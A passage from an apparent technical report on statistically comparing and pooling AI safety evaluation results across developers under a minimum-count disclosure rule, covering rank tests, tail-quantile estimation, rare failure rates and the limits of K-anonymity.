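T = ΣUᵢ / √(ΣVᵢ).

If the safeguard has no effect, T approximately follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst uses this distribution to calculate the p-value.

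The weighted within-site test first puts every site on the same scale, with Zᵢ = Uᵢ/√Vᵢ, and then combines the sites with weights aᵢ:

T = ΣaᵢZᵢ / √(Σaᵢ²).

The test has the most power when each weight is proportional to the value of Zᵢ that the analyst expects if the safeguard works. If the safeguard works equally well everywhere, that value is proportional to nᵢmᵢ/√Vᵢ. When there are no ties, using these weights is equivalent to dividing each Uᵢ by Nᵢ + 1 before adding.

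Van Elteren (1960), in *On the combination of independent two-sample tests of Wilcoxon*, derived the same weights for combining Mann-Whitney tests on data gathered under different conditions. He called the combined test "locally best" because it has the most power against small differences that are about the same at every site. An auditor could check the developers' combined result with standard statistics software, which still includes the test. *The NPAR1WAY Procedure*, in the SAS documentation, lists 1/(N + 1) as the default weight.

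Fisher's method combines the p-values p₁, p₂ and so on from the L sites:

T = −2 Σ log pᵢ.

If the safeguard has no effect, T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. Small p-values make T large.

The pooled-table test needs the merged table of score bands. With fᵢ transcripts without the safeguard in band i and gⱼ with it in band j, the statistic is

U = ΣᵢΣⱼ fᵢgⱼS(i, j),

where S is +1 if band j is higher than band i, −1 if it is lower, and 0 if they are the same band. All the transcripts in a band count as tied, and the variance formula above allows for that. This is the only one of the four tests that compares transcripts from different developers.

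### Why the missing pairs matter so little

Each transcript takes part in many comparisons, most of which add little information to the rest. If an unsafeguarded transcript at the largest developer scores above 600 of the 698 safeguarded ones there, it is clearly near the top of the range. Comparing it with another 802 safeguarded transcripts at other developers would locate it only slightly more precisely.

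The weighted test loses little power, as the variance of Uᵢ shows. Let θ be the probability that a safeguarded transcript scores higher than an unsafeguarded one, minus the probability that it scores lower, and suppose θ is the same at every site. With n transcripts in each group and no ties, Uᵢ has mean n²θ and variance n²(2n + 1)/3. The weighted test adds up the sites' squared signal-to-noise ratios, which gives 3θ²Σn²/(2n + 1). Each term n²/(2n + 1) is very close to (n − ½)/2, so the test loses about half a transcript per group at each site, whatever the site's size. The relative efficiency is 99.9% for the three developers and would be 99.7% with ten sites.

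The sum test is less efficient because it gives large sites too much influence. The largest of the three developers has 47% of the transcripts but 59% of the within-site pairs, while the smallest has 22% of the transcripts and 13% of the pairs. For this test the squared ratio of signal to noise is about (θΣn²)² / (⅔Σn³), compared with 1.5θ²Σn for the full data. Dividing one by the other gives the relative efficiency:

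(Σn²)² / (Σn × Σn³).

This equals 1 if all the sites are the same size. For the three developers it is 0.93. If ten sites with 56 to 307 transcripts per group had the same total, it would be 0.85, which is equivalent to discarding 225 of the 1,500 transcripts in each group. The weighted test uses the same data, so the developers have no reason to accept that loss.

### The simulation

Becher and colleagues tested all four methods on simulated data. They created 1,500 values in each group, divided them among 3, 5 or 10 sites of unequal size, and built the pooled table with K = 10. Every site had equal numbers of treated and untreated cases. The values followed normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and treatment shifted them by between 0 and 0.1. In most settings the average level also varied between sites, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. In some, the effect of treatment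 varied too.

These effects are small. After a shift of 0.1, a random value from the treated group is higher than one from the other group 52.8% of the time.

The table gives median p-values from simulations with ten sites, where the standard deviation was 0.1 for site levels and 0.05 for treatment effects. A lower median means more power. The last column gives the relative efficiencies calculated from the medians.

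| Test | Shift 0.05 | Shift 0.075 | Shift 0.1 | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.0921 | 0.0228 | 0.0037 | 100% |
| Weighted within-site | 0.0908 | 0.0224 | 0.0036 | 100–101% |
| Pooled table | 0.0949 | 0.0234 | 0.0038 | 97–101% |
| Sum | 0.1050 | 0.0304 | 0.0066 | 84–89% |
| Fisher | 0.0917 | 0.0274 | 0.0049 | not comparable |

The conversion assumes that the p-values are one-sided, meaning that they come from a test for a shift in one stated direction. With 1,500 values per group and a shift of 0.1, the full-data test should give a typical Z of 2.67, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.0038 or a two-sided one of 0.0075. The published median is 0.0037, which fits the one-sided assumption well.

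Relative efficiency is the squared ratio of the Z values. For the sum test at a shift of 0.1, the median p-value of 0.0066 corresponds to Z = 2.48, and the full-data median to Z = 2.68, so the relative efficiency is (2.48/2.68)², or 86%. Across the five shifts that Becher and colleagues published for this setting, the pooled table loses roughly 0 to 3% of the efficiency, and the sum test loses 11 to 16%, close to the 15% expected from the site sizes. The medians come from a finite number of simulations, so a difference of one percentage point means little.

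The weighted test did slightly better than the full-data test, even though it uses less information, because it doesn't compare values from different sites. Differences between the sites obscure the effect of treatment in those comparisons. The weighted test's advantage grew when the sites differed more. For a supplementary table, Becher and colleagues set the standard deviation of the site levels to 0.2 and the shift to about 0.063, with the same effect at all ten sites. The median p-value was 0.0480 for the weighted test and 0.0504 for the full-data test, an efficiency gain of about 3%.

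AI developers' harnesses could easily differ by more than that. If scores were normally distributed and developers' average scores varied as much as transcript scores do within one developer, the full-data and pooled-table tests would lose about a third of their efficiency with three developers and nearly half with ten. The weighted test would lose none, as long as the safeguard shifted scores by the same amount at every developer.

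The weighted test also agreed best with the full-data test on individual datasets. The pooled table gave similar results on average, but its p-values varied more widely around the full-data ones. A result close to the 5% cutoff could be significant in the pooled table but not in the raw data, or the reverse. If developers use a fixed cutoff, they should choose the test before anyone sees the results.

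### Where Fisher's method goes wrong

Fisher's method gives a p-value from 56 transcripts per group the same weight as one from 307. *Optimally weighted Z test*, a paper on combining p-values, reports that this makes Fisher's method less powerful than a weighted combination when studies differ in size. Weights equal to the square root of each study's sample size work well, and the weighted within-site test uses almost the same weights when the groups are balanced.

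Even with sites of equal size, Fisher's method is poor at detecting a modest effect that appears at every site. If three such sites each get a one-sided p-value of 0.10, the combined p-value is 0.032 with Fisher's method and 0.013 with the weighted test.

Fisher's method is better at detecting a strong effect at one site, but its result can be misleading. Suppose a safeguard works very well at one developer, with a p-value of 0.001, and backfires just as strongly at another of the same size, with a p-value of 0.999. In the weighted test, the two results cancel and the combined p-value is 0.5. With Fisher's method it is 0.008, because a p-value near 1 adds almost nothing to the total and cannot reduce it. A developer would be making a serious mistake if it treated 0.008 as evidence for installing the safeguard.

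In the simulation by Becher and colleagues, Fisher's method sometimes looked more powerful than the full-data test. With three sites and effects that varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.1, the median p-value was 0.016 for Fisher's method and 0.046 for the full data. Much of that apparent advantage came from differences between the sites, and Fisher's method also produced more false positives than the other tests.

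### False positives when effects vary

When treatment had no effect at any site, all the tests gave false positives at the intended rate. Becher and colleagues then kept the average effect at zero but let it vary between sites with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 8% of p-values fell below 0.05, and about 2.5% fell below 0.01. The full-data test had the same problem, so the variation between sites causes it, not the use of summaries.

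With only a few sites, the positive and negative effects rarely balance exactly. The average effect at the chosen sites is then a little above or below zero, and a large sample detects it. The formulas above give approximate rates for a weighted one-sided test on the three developers' 1,500 transcripts per group:

| Standard deviation of the effect between developers | False positives at a nominal 5% |
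|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 31% |

This problem gets worse with more transcripts and better with more developers. Ten times as many transcripts from the same three developers would raise the 10% in the table to 27%, because the test would detect even smaller imbalances. Spreading the original 1,500 transcripts over the ten sites in the simulation would lower the 10% to about 7%.

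These results are correct if the three developers claim only that the safeguard reduced misconduct on average across their own models. They become errors if the developers conclude that it would also help at a fourth developer. A standards body would be making this broader claim if it recommended the safeguard to the whole industry. AI developers train their models in different ways, so the safeguard's effects could plausibly vary more between them than in the simulation, although nobody seems to have measured this.

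A more cautious analysis counts each developer as one observation. It estimates θ for each developer and tests whether the average is large compared with the variation between developers. With three developers, the average would have to be 2.92 standard errors from zero to be significant in a one-sided test at 5%, compared with 1.64 for a test on the pooled transcripts. With ten developers, it would have to be 1.83. A general claim therefore needs data from more developers, rather than more transcripts from the same three.

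For effects that differ widely, Van Elteren also suggested a "designfree" test, which divides each Uᵢ by its number of pairs so that every site has the same influence. By his formula, this reduces efficiency by about 9% for the three developers and 25% for the ten simulated sites. The test prevents the largest developer from deciding the result, which the smaller ones might value, but it hardly reduces the false positives.

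Another kind of false positive can arise within a single site. *Cramér-type moderate deviations for Studentized two-sample U-statistics with applications* (2014) notes that the ordinary Mann-Whitney test is valid only if the two groups have identical distributions when there is no effect. A safeguard might violate this condition by making scores more variable without making them higher or lower overall. In the extreme case, where the groups are the same size and one has almost no variation, a nominal 5% one-sided test would give false positives about 9% of the time. The paper recommends a Studentized version, which estimates the variance of U from the data. Each developer could calculate this statistic locally and release it in place of Zᵢ.

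### What the score bands cost

The pooled-table test treats every transcript in a band as tied, so its efficiency depends on the number and size of the bands. Julious, Campbell and colleagues (2000), in *Sample sizes for cancer trials where Health Related Quality of Life*, give a formula for the number of patients that a Mann-Whitney test needs when the results fall into ordered categories. If pᵢ is the share of patients in category i, the number is proportional to

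1 / (1 − Σpᵢ³).

The expression 1 − Σpᵢ³ is nearly the same as the bracket in the variance formula. It applies when the treatment multiplies the odds of falling below any cutoff by the same factor, as happens when a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal) shifts. Merging categories then multiplies both the average of U and its variance by f. Efficiency depends on the squared average divided by the variance, so it is multiplied by f²/f = f.

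With B equally full bands, every pᵢ is 1/B and the sum of the cubes is B × 1/B³ = 1/B². The efficiency relative to ungrouped ranks is therefore 1 − 1/B². The same calculation for a normal shift gives somewhat larger losses:

| Number of equally full bands | Efficiency, logistic shift | Efficiency, normal shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 83% |
| 5 | 96% | 93% |
| 10 | 99% | 98% |
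| 20 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

In *The number of response categories in ordered response models*, Iannario, Monti and Scalera (2021) found the same pattern in more complicated models. In a logistic model with two yes-or-no predictors and responses spread evenly across the categories, the variance of the estimates was 17% higher with 3 categories than with 20, 5.5% higher with 5, and 1% higher with 10. They concluded that adding categories usually helps a lot up to about 7 and little beyond 10.

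A threshold of 10 allows far more bands than that. The largest of the three developers has 698 transcripts per group and could fill up to 69 bands, although the algorithm would make fewer because both groups have to reach the threshold. Even if the developers raised K to 100, the largest could still fill up to six bands and would lose only around 3% of the test's power. For an overall comparison, developers can therefore use a much stricter threshold than hospitals do, although this would make estimates for the most severe transcripts worse.

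The test is less efficient when the bands hold unequal shares of the results. Julious and colleagues used the anxiety scores of 266 lung cancer patients, on a scale from 0 to 21, to plan a hypothetical trial. The trial needed 282 patients with the scores grouped into 15 categories and 414 with only two, "case" and "non-case". Adding a third category reduced the number only to 400, because 73% of patients were still in the top category. Splitting that category reduced it to 310.

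AI developers are likely to have the opposite pattern, with most transcripts scoring near zero. In the earlier table of 240 transcripts, 139 scored from 0 to 19, so the five original bands had an efficiency of only 79% compared with ungrouped scores. By the formula, merging the top three bands to satisfy the threshold should have reduced efficiency by another 0.4%. The actual loss was about 7%, with Z changing from −2.39 to −2.31 and the one-sided p-value from 0.008 to 0.010. The formula assumes that the safeguard changes the odds equally at every cutoff, but in this table it had the most effect on the most severe transcripts, which the merger combined. The result is still significant, but safeguards against severe misconduct may often follow this pattern.

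### The separate cost of using ranks

All these losses are relative to a Mann-Whitney test on the full data. Replacing scores with ranks can also lose power, even if developers pool everything. For normally distributed data, the Mann-Whitney test has an efficiency of 3/π, or 95.5%, compared with the t-test. A theorem from 1956 shows that the efficiency is at least 86.4% for any shift in a continuous distribution.

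The Mann-Whitney test's efficiency relative to the t-test has no upper limit. For the exponential distribution, whose density is highest at its minimum and falls away in a long tail, the Mann-Whitney test needs a third as much data as the t-test to detect a small shift. Hodges and Lehmann (1962) argue in *Rank Methods for Combination of Independent Experiments in Analysis of Variance* that the t-test may often be the less efficient test on realistic data, because a few extreme values or gross errors can disrupt it.

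The t-test can be computed exactly from summary statistics, and for normal data it gains about 5% over the weighted rank test. But severity scores with many low values and a few very high ones don't fit a normal distribution well, and for these the t-test could lose much more than 5%.

### Conditions outside the simulation

The smallest site in the simulation had 56 cases in each group, but Hodges and Lehmann calculated the test's efficiency for smaller sites. If each site has k observations across both groups, the efficiency relative to the t-test for normal data is (3/π) × k/(k + 1). That is 87% when k is 10 and 64% when k is 2. A developer with 15 transcripts per group has k = 30 and loses 3% of its efficiency because of its size, so the weighted test can include quite small companies. The loss would be larger if developers also ranked transcripts separately for each type of task, because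 each set would be much smaller.

The pooled table handles small developers worse. A developer with 15 transcripts in each group cannot fill two bands, so the algorithm spreads each group's transcripts across the table in the pattern already there. Its results appear to confirm whatever difference the table already showed, even if its transcripts show none. One such developer would have little effect, but if developers that small supplied 500 of the 1,500 transcripts in each group, Z would be about 22% too large, and a nominal 5% test would give false positives about 9% of the time.

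The simulation also gave every site equally large groups, which protects the pooled table from differences between harnesses. Suppose that a safeguard does nothing, and that developer A's strict grader marks 20% of transcripts as severe while developer B's marks 10%. A contributes 800 transcripts without the safeguard and 200 with it, and B does the reverse. In the pooled table, 18% of the unsafeguarded transcripts and 12% of the safeguarded ones are severe, and the test shows a highly significant improvement. Pooling the raw data would give the same wrong answer. The weighted test would correctly show no difference at either developer, but it cannot be used if each developer has run only one of the two groups.

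Many safety tests produce only a pass or a fail, which is the same as using two bands from the start. With a failure rate of 5%, the factor 1 − Σpᵢ³ is about 0.14, so detecting the same change in the odds takes about seven times as many transcripts as with a finely graded, evenly spread score. This loss comes from the pass/fail scoring. If every count reaches the threshold, each developer can release its exact numbers of passes and failures, and the analyst loses nothing more by working from summaries.

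Medical trials offer some evidence of the power such scoring loses in practice. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information, involved in dichotomisation* (Erik, 2026) describes a study of 21,435 randomised trials. The two-thirds with a yes-or-no outcome had larger samples on average than those with a numerical outcome, but also larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The two groups may also have studied different kinds of treatment, so the scoring may not explain the whole gap. Developers that already grade severity on a scale would still do well to keep the scale when they pool results.

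Finally, the simulated cases were independent, but developers often run the same prompt several times. Suppose each group has 300 different prompts, each run five times, and the ranks of two runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,500 runs then contain only as much information as 500 independent ones. A test that treated all 1,500 as independent would give false positives about 17% of the time instead of 5%. The developers could average the runs of each prompt before ranking them, or use a test designed for grouped data. *ULV* (2024) describes one for medical studies that measure many cells from each patient. It compares each patient in one group with each patient in the other, using a rank statistic on their cells. In an AI evaluation, prompts would take the place of patients and runs the place of cells.

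## Estimating tails and rare failures from thresholded tables

The median severity score is a poor guide to safety when most runs are harmless. If 95% of transcripts score near zero with or without a safeguard, the two medians will be almost the same, and the safeguard's value depends on the other 5%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen after release, and much of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to cause one.

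Rare failures can also change which model looks safer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled repeatedly, Llama looked safer until about 1,000 samples per request, but by 10,000 it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 64% for Qwen.

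Developers who want to compare the worst 2% of transcripts need the 0.98 quantile. Only 30 of the three developers' 1,500 unsafeguarded transcripts lie above it, including 6 or 7 from the smallest developer. Becher and colleagues tested three ways to estimate such a quantile without pooling the scores.

### Minimising the quantile loss

The first method treats the quantile as the answer to a minimisation problem. For a fraction p, it looks for the value q that minimises

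(1 − p) × Σ(q − y) over scores y below q, plus p × Σ(y − q) over the other scores.

With p = 0.98, a score one point above q adds 0.98 to the loss and a score one point below adds 0.02. The total loss is lowest when there are 49 scores below q for every one above, which makes q the 0.98 quantile. A central computer sends a value of q to each site, each site returns its loss and the slope of the loss at that value, and the computer uses the sums to choose a better q.

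The estimate is as good as one from the pooled data, but the sites' replies leak their data. At a site with n scores, of which B lie below q, the slope is B − pn. The smallest developer has 326 unsafeguarded transcripts, 3 of them above 90, so at q = 90 its slope is 323 − 319.48 = 3.52. Anyone who knows n and p can add back 319.48 and learn that 3 transcripts scored above 90, a count that a threshold of 10 would hide. Further queries, at values such as 95 and 97, would locate each score exactly, because the slope changes only where there is a score. Becher and colleagues therefore used this method only as a benchmark for the other two.

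### Fitting a curve to the table

The second method needs only the published table. It looks for a transformation that makes the scores follow a normal distribution, then reads the quantile off the fitted curve. The Yeo-Johnson transformation has one adjustable number, λ. For scores of zero or more it is

h(x) = ((1 + x)^λ − 1)/λ, or log(1 + x) if λ = 0.

(A mirror-image formula covers negative values.) At λ = 1 the shape of the data stays the same, and smaller values of λ pull in a long upper tail. The method has four steps:

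1. For each inner boundary b in the table, find the share of transcripts below it, F(b), and convert that share to z = Φ⁻¹(F(b)), the point on the standard normal curve with the same share below it.
2. Choose the λ between 0 and 2 that gives the highest correlation between h(b) and z.
3. Fit a straight line, h(b) ≈ a₀ + a₁z.
4. Estimate the quantile as h⁻¹(a₀ + a₁Φ⁻¹(p)), which means reading the line at the right point and undoing the transformation.

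In this invented example, a developer has published a coarse table of 100 transcripts:

| Boundary | Share below | z | log(1 + boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | −1 | 1.61 |
| 9 | 50% | 0 | 2.30 |
| 19 | 84% | 1 | 3.00 |

With λ = 0 the points lie on the line 2.30 + 0.69z. The 0.98 quantile corresponds to z = 2.05, where the line reaches 3.73, and undoing the logarithm gives a score of about 40. Spreading the top 16 transcripts evenly between 19 and 100 is simpler and would put the 0.98 quantile at about 90, but Becher and colleagues tried that kind of interpolation and got poor results. The table can't show which estimate is right, because its counts would be the same if 3 of those 16 transcripts had scored above 90.

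### Fitting the curve from sums

The third method fits the same transformation without a table. For severity scores, it chooses the λ that maximises the log-likelihood

−(N/2) log σ² + (λ − 1) Σ log(1 + x),

where N is the total number of scores and σ² is the variance of the transformed scores. The first term favours a small variance, and the second prevents the method from achieving one merely by shrinking the scale. For each λ, a site needs to release only the sum of its transformed scores and the sum of their squares, along with its number of scores and the sum of log(1 + x), which don't depend on λ. The central computer adds these up and searches for the best λ. The estimated quantile is then h⁻¹(μ + σΦ⁻¹(p)), where μ is the mean of the transformed scores.

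The search normally takes several rounds, but the computer can send every site the same list of λ values and collect all the sums at once. Becher and colleagues consider this method safer than the quantile loss because nobody can read the scores directly off the sums. That is true of a few sums, but each extra λ adds two equations about the same scores. If a site returned exact sums for as many λ values as it had transcripts, the sums could in principle determine every score. Rounding would make recovering the scores impractical at a large site, but a developer with 15 transcripts should limit the list.

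Marchand, Muzellec and colleagues (2022), in *SecureFedYJ*, removed the intermediate sums. They proved that the likelihood has a single peak, so a search requires only the direction in which to move λ at each step. The sites compute that direction under secure multi-party computation and reveal only the final λ, mean and variance, which match those from the pooled data. The method takes about 40 rounds of cryptography and assumes that every site follows the protocol.

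### How accurate the estimates were

Becher and colleagues compared the three methods on 1,500 simulated scores, divided among 3, 5 or 10 sites of the same unequal sizes as before. They drew the scores from gamma distributions, which start at zero and have a long upper tail. The shape parameter was either 4 or 10, with 4 giving the more skewed distribution, and the scale varied slightly between sites. They ran each setting 2,000 times.

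The next table gives the average squared error as a multiple of the benchmark's, calculated from the figures that Becher and colleagues published in a supplement.

| Distribution | Sites | Table fit: 0.02 | Table fit: median | Table fit: 0.98 | Likelihood fit: 0.02 | Likelihood fit: median | Likelihood fit: 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skewed | 3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
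| More skewed | 10 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Less skewed | 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Less skewed | 10 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The table fit was slightly more accurate than the benchmark for the median and quartiles, even though it obeyed the threshold rule. A fitted curve uses all the scores, while the benchmark depends mainly on the few near the quantile. The likelihood fit has the same advantage and loses no information from grouping scores into bands, so it reduced the squared error at the two extreme quantiles by 14 to 44%.

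The table fit did worst with ten sites and the more skewed distribution. Its squared error was almost 3 times the benchmark's at the 0.02 quantile and about 80% larger at 0.98. The typical error at 0.98 was about 4% of the true value, compared with about 3% for the benchmark, which would be acceptable in most safety comparisons.

The number of sites matters because the largest site sets the first boundaries. With three sites, the largest site's top band holds 18 of its 698 scores (the last full ten and the 8 left over), or 2.6%. With ten sites, the largest has 307 scores, and its top band holds 17 of them, or 5.5%. The smaller sites have too few scores in that band to split it. The 0.98 quantile therefore lies well beyond the last inner boundary, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

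### Why a near-normal curve misses the tail

No power transformation makes a gamma distribution exactly normal, and a single λ has to fit both tails and the middle. Most of the boundaries are in the middle, so the middle largely determines the fit. Undoing the transformation stretches the scale at the top and magnifies any error there. With ten sites and the more skewed distribution, the table fit overestimated the 0.98 quantile by 0.088 standard deviations on average. The likelihood fit, which uses no bands, still overestimated it by 0.061, so much of the error came from the shape of the curve and would remain with more transcripts. Becher and colleagues suggest separate transformations for the two tails.

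Even after transformation, severity scores could fit a normal distribution much worse than gamma data do. If most transcripts score exactly 0, those transcripts will still share one value after any transformation, and a normal distribution has no such spike. A second cluster of scores near 90 would also worsen the fit.

Jones and colleagues found evidence of this problem in AI models. They generated prompts asking for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances and estimated the probability that each would produce a harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to try to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. A bell curve fitted to the whole sample, on a transformed scale, underestimated this maximum 72% of the time. A method that used only the ten highest probabilities in the sample underestimated it 34% of the time and had smaller errors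 on average.

That method converts each probability P to a score ψ = −log(−log P). Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls roughly in a straight line, so Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. A table with K = 10 would merge exactly those ten prompts into one band. A developer could instead fit the line and release only its slope and intercept. DataSHIELD's default limit of about one parameter for every three records would allow these two numbers from ten records. But the forecasts depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the top ten.

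For quantities with no upper limit, such as the money an agent spends, sites can share a measure of how heavy the tail is. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler, 2021) uses the Hill estimator, which is the average of log(x/t) over a site's k largest values x, where t is the next largest value. If the sites have the same kind of tail, weighting each site's estimate by its k gives practically the same accuracy as pooling the data. Severity scores stop at 100, so the method doesn't suit them.

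Another option is a sketch, a compressed summary from which an analyst can estimate any quantile. *FedPS* (2026) describes two kinds. The KLL sketch limits the error in rank to a fixed share of the total number of values. With 1,500 transcripts, a 1% error is 15 ranks, which is half of the 30 transcripts above the 0.98 quantile. The REQ sketch can be much more accurate near the top because its error shrinks towards the end of the range. But it does this by keeping the most extreme values themselves, which the threshold rule is meant to protect.

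### Nine failures against none

Suppose two developers each run their model 5,000 times on a pass-or-fail test, using the same prompts and harness, and one model fails 9 times while the other never fails. If the models were equally safe, all nine failures would come from the same model only about 0.4% of the time (2 × ½⁹), so this is strong evidence of a difference.

With K = 10, the first developer can't publish its count of 9 failures. The only other cell is the 4,991 passes, and merging the two leaves 5,000 runs with unknown results. The second developer can publish its 0. Even a reader who guesses that the missing count is between 1 and 9 can't tell how strong the evidence is, since 1 failure against 0 wouldn't show a difference between the two developers.

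The lowest nonzero failure rate a developer can publish from 5,000 runs is 10/5,000, or 0.2%. Many serious failures are rarer than that. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Sixteen had rates below 0.2%, including all eleven kinds of disallowed content. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's rates.

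| Misbehaviour | Rate per 100,000 responses | Expected failures in 5,000 | Responses needed for a 95% chance of at least 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 322 | 16 | 4,900 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 110 | 5.5 | 14,000 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 0.8 | 99,000 |
| Supporting extremism | 4.6 | 0.2 | 340,000 |

A threshold of 10 would cost OpenAI less than a small developer, because its sample for GPT-5.4 contained about 700,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues also used the number ten for a different purpose. They assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. For a misbehaviour with rate θ, the probability of fewer than ten cases in N responses is

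Σ C(N, k) θᵏ(1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 9.

To allow for up to ten new kinds at once, they required this to be at most 0.5%, which gave a detectable rate of about 0.003%. No release rule can recover failures that never appear in the sample. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

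### Getting rare failures past the threshold

The simplest solution is to run more tests. A model with a true failure rate of 0.18% has a 41% chance of failing at least ten times in 5,000 runs and a 98% chance in 10,000. Observing the rarest failures in the table at least ten times would take hundreds of thousands of runs.

Developers can reduce that number by making failures more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from the altered version, and weighted each harmful answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, a number in which ordinary testing would usually find no failures. Such an estimate could be based on far more than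 ten harmful answers, so it could meet a threshold even though the failure is very rare.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates a small probability as the product of several larger ones. For example, a developer could run 100 random prompts and keep the 10 with the most severe responses. It would then generate 100 variations of those prompts whose responses are at least as severe as the least severe of the 10, keep the worst 10 again, and generate another 100 the same way. If 20 of the final 100 count as failures, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%, and every count is at least 10. The paper tests the method on overlong and repetitive answers, using artificial prompts. The resulting probabilities can be used to compare models on the same prompts, but they don't estimate how often failures happen in real use.

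Both methods need a score or a model that the tester can adjust. Developers with ordinary counts can instead add them up under secure multi-party computation and apply the threshold only to the total. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (2021) uses secure summation on whole tables and estimates quantiles from the total. For the three developers, bands of ten transcripts in a combined table of 1,500 could isolate the top 0.7%, however many sites had contributed.

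Two developers can't compare their models by adding their counts, because the total mixes the groups they want to compare. Totals are more useful for testing a shared safeguard. If three developers have 9, 4 and 6 failures without the safeguard, they can publish the total of 19. But if the safeguard reduces the total to 3, they can't publish that number, although they could have published 12. The threshold rule hides the results of good safeguards more often than those of mediocre ones, unless the safeguard reduces the count to 0. The developers could avoid this by computing the test under encryption and releasing only the p-value.

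Severity scores help because they also count near misses. Suppose the model with 9 failures also had 40 less serious incidents, and the model with none had 15. Both developers can publish the merged counts, 49 and 15, which are even stronger evidence of a difference than 9 and 0. But the merged counts cover a broader kind of misconduct, and would be misleading if a model had many near misses but never failed. If no scale exists, running each prompt repeatedly can provide one, since two prompts that both passed once may have very different probabilities of failure.

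Developers can also publish small counts with noise. With ε = 1 for each model's failure count, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If there were nine failures in total, a published gap of 9 would have a p-value of about 0.013 instead of 0.004, so the evidence would be weaker but still useful. *Sample and Threshold Differential Privacy* (Bharadwaj and Cormode, 2021) gets a formal privacy guarantee without adding noise, by taking a random sample of the records and then removing small counts. The paper acknowledges that this may obscure minorities and outliers, so it would not help with rare failures.

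Adding noise to the counts can also hide rare failures when developers track many categories. If one transcript can count towards all 20 of the categories that OpenAI tracks, a total ε of 1 leaves only 0.05 for each. The noise in every count would then have a standard deviation of about 28, which is too large to distinguish 9 failures from none.

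## Where K-anonymity fails to protect

K-anonymity ensures that nobody can tell which of at least K records belongs to a particular person. It doesn't limit what those K records have in common, or what a reader can work out by comparing the release with other information. Researchers have exploited both weaknesses, mostly in medical, census and student data. Some attacks work just as well on tables of evaluation scores, while others need details such as age and postcode, which those tables can leave out.

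### Groups that share a secret

Ganta and colleagues give an invented hospital table that groups patients by postcode area and age, with K = 4. All four patients in their thirties have cancer. An employer who knows that a 35-year-old employee went to that hospital can't tell which of the four rows is hers, but learns that she has cancer.

A table of evaluation results can fail in the same way if it has a second attribute. Suppose a developer breaks down its severity scores by type of request, and all 14 conversations about obtaining pathogens fall in the 80–100 band. The developer publishes 14 for that band and 0 for the others, which the threshold rule allows. Anyone who knows that a user's conversation is among the 14 can then tell that the model gave that user a dangerous answer, and competitors learn that all 14 requests succeeded.

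Two extensions of K-anonymity try to prevent this by also looking at the sensitive value, here the diagnosis or the score. The first, l-diversity, requires variety within each group. In the version that Ganta and colleagues tested, p(s) is the share of the group with the value s, and every group must satisfy

−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log l.

The left side is the group's entropy, a measure of variety. It is 0 for the four cancer patients, so their group fails for any l above 1. Among the patients under 30 in the same table, one has AIDS, one has heart disease and two have viral infections, so their group passes for l up to about 2.8. The second extension, t-closeness, requires the distribution of values in each group to be within a distance t of the distribution in the whole table.

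Neither extension suits safety data well. If 5% of all runs fail, the pass-or-fail results for the whole dataset have an l of 1.2. At least one group in any breakdown must have an l that low or lower, so no breakdown could reach even l = 2. T-closeness limits the differences developers want to measure. Suppose 20% of runs fail without a safeguard and 5% fail with it, and the two groups are equal in size. The overall rate is 12.5%, so each group is 7.5 percentage points away from it, and a limit of t = 0.05 would forbid releasing the table.

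Both extensions also make the data much coarser. In one of the census datasets that Ganta and colleagues used, the average group had 45 people at K = 10. Adding l-diversity with l = 5 raised this to about 450, and adding t-closeness with t = 0.4 raised it to almost 1,300.

An attacker can sometimes guess a person's sensitive value even when the people in their group have different values. Cormode (2018), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, re-examined an attack by Dan Kifer on releases that list the people in each group and the group's sensitive values, but not who has which value. The attacker matches people to values at random, learns which characteristics tend to go with which values, uses this to improve the matches, and repeats. In census data with occupation as the sensitive value, the attack clearly beat guessing when groups were small. With groups of seven, it was right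 less than 30% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing, and merging the groups weakened it further.

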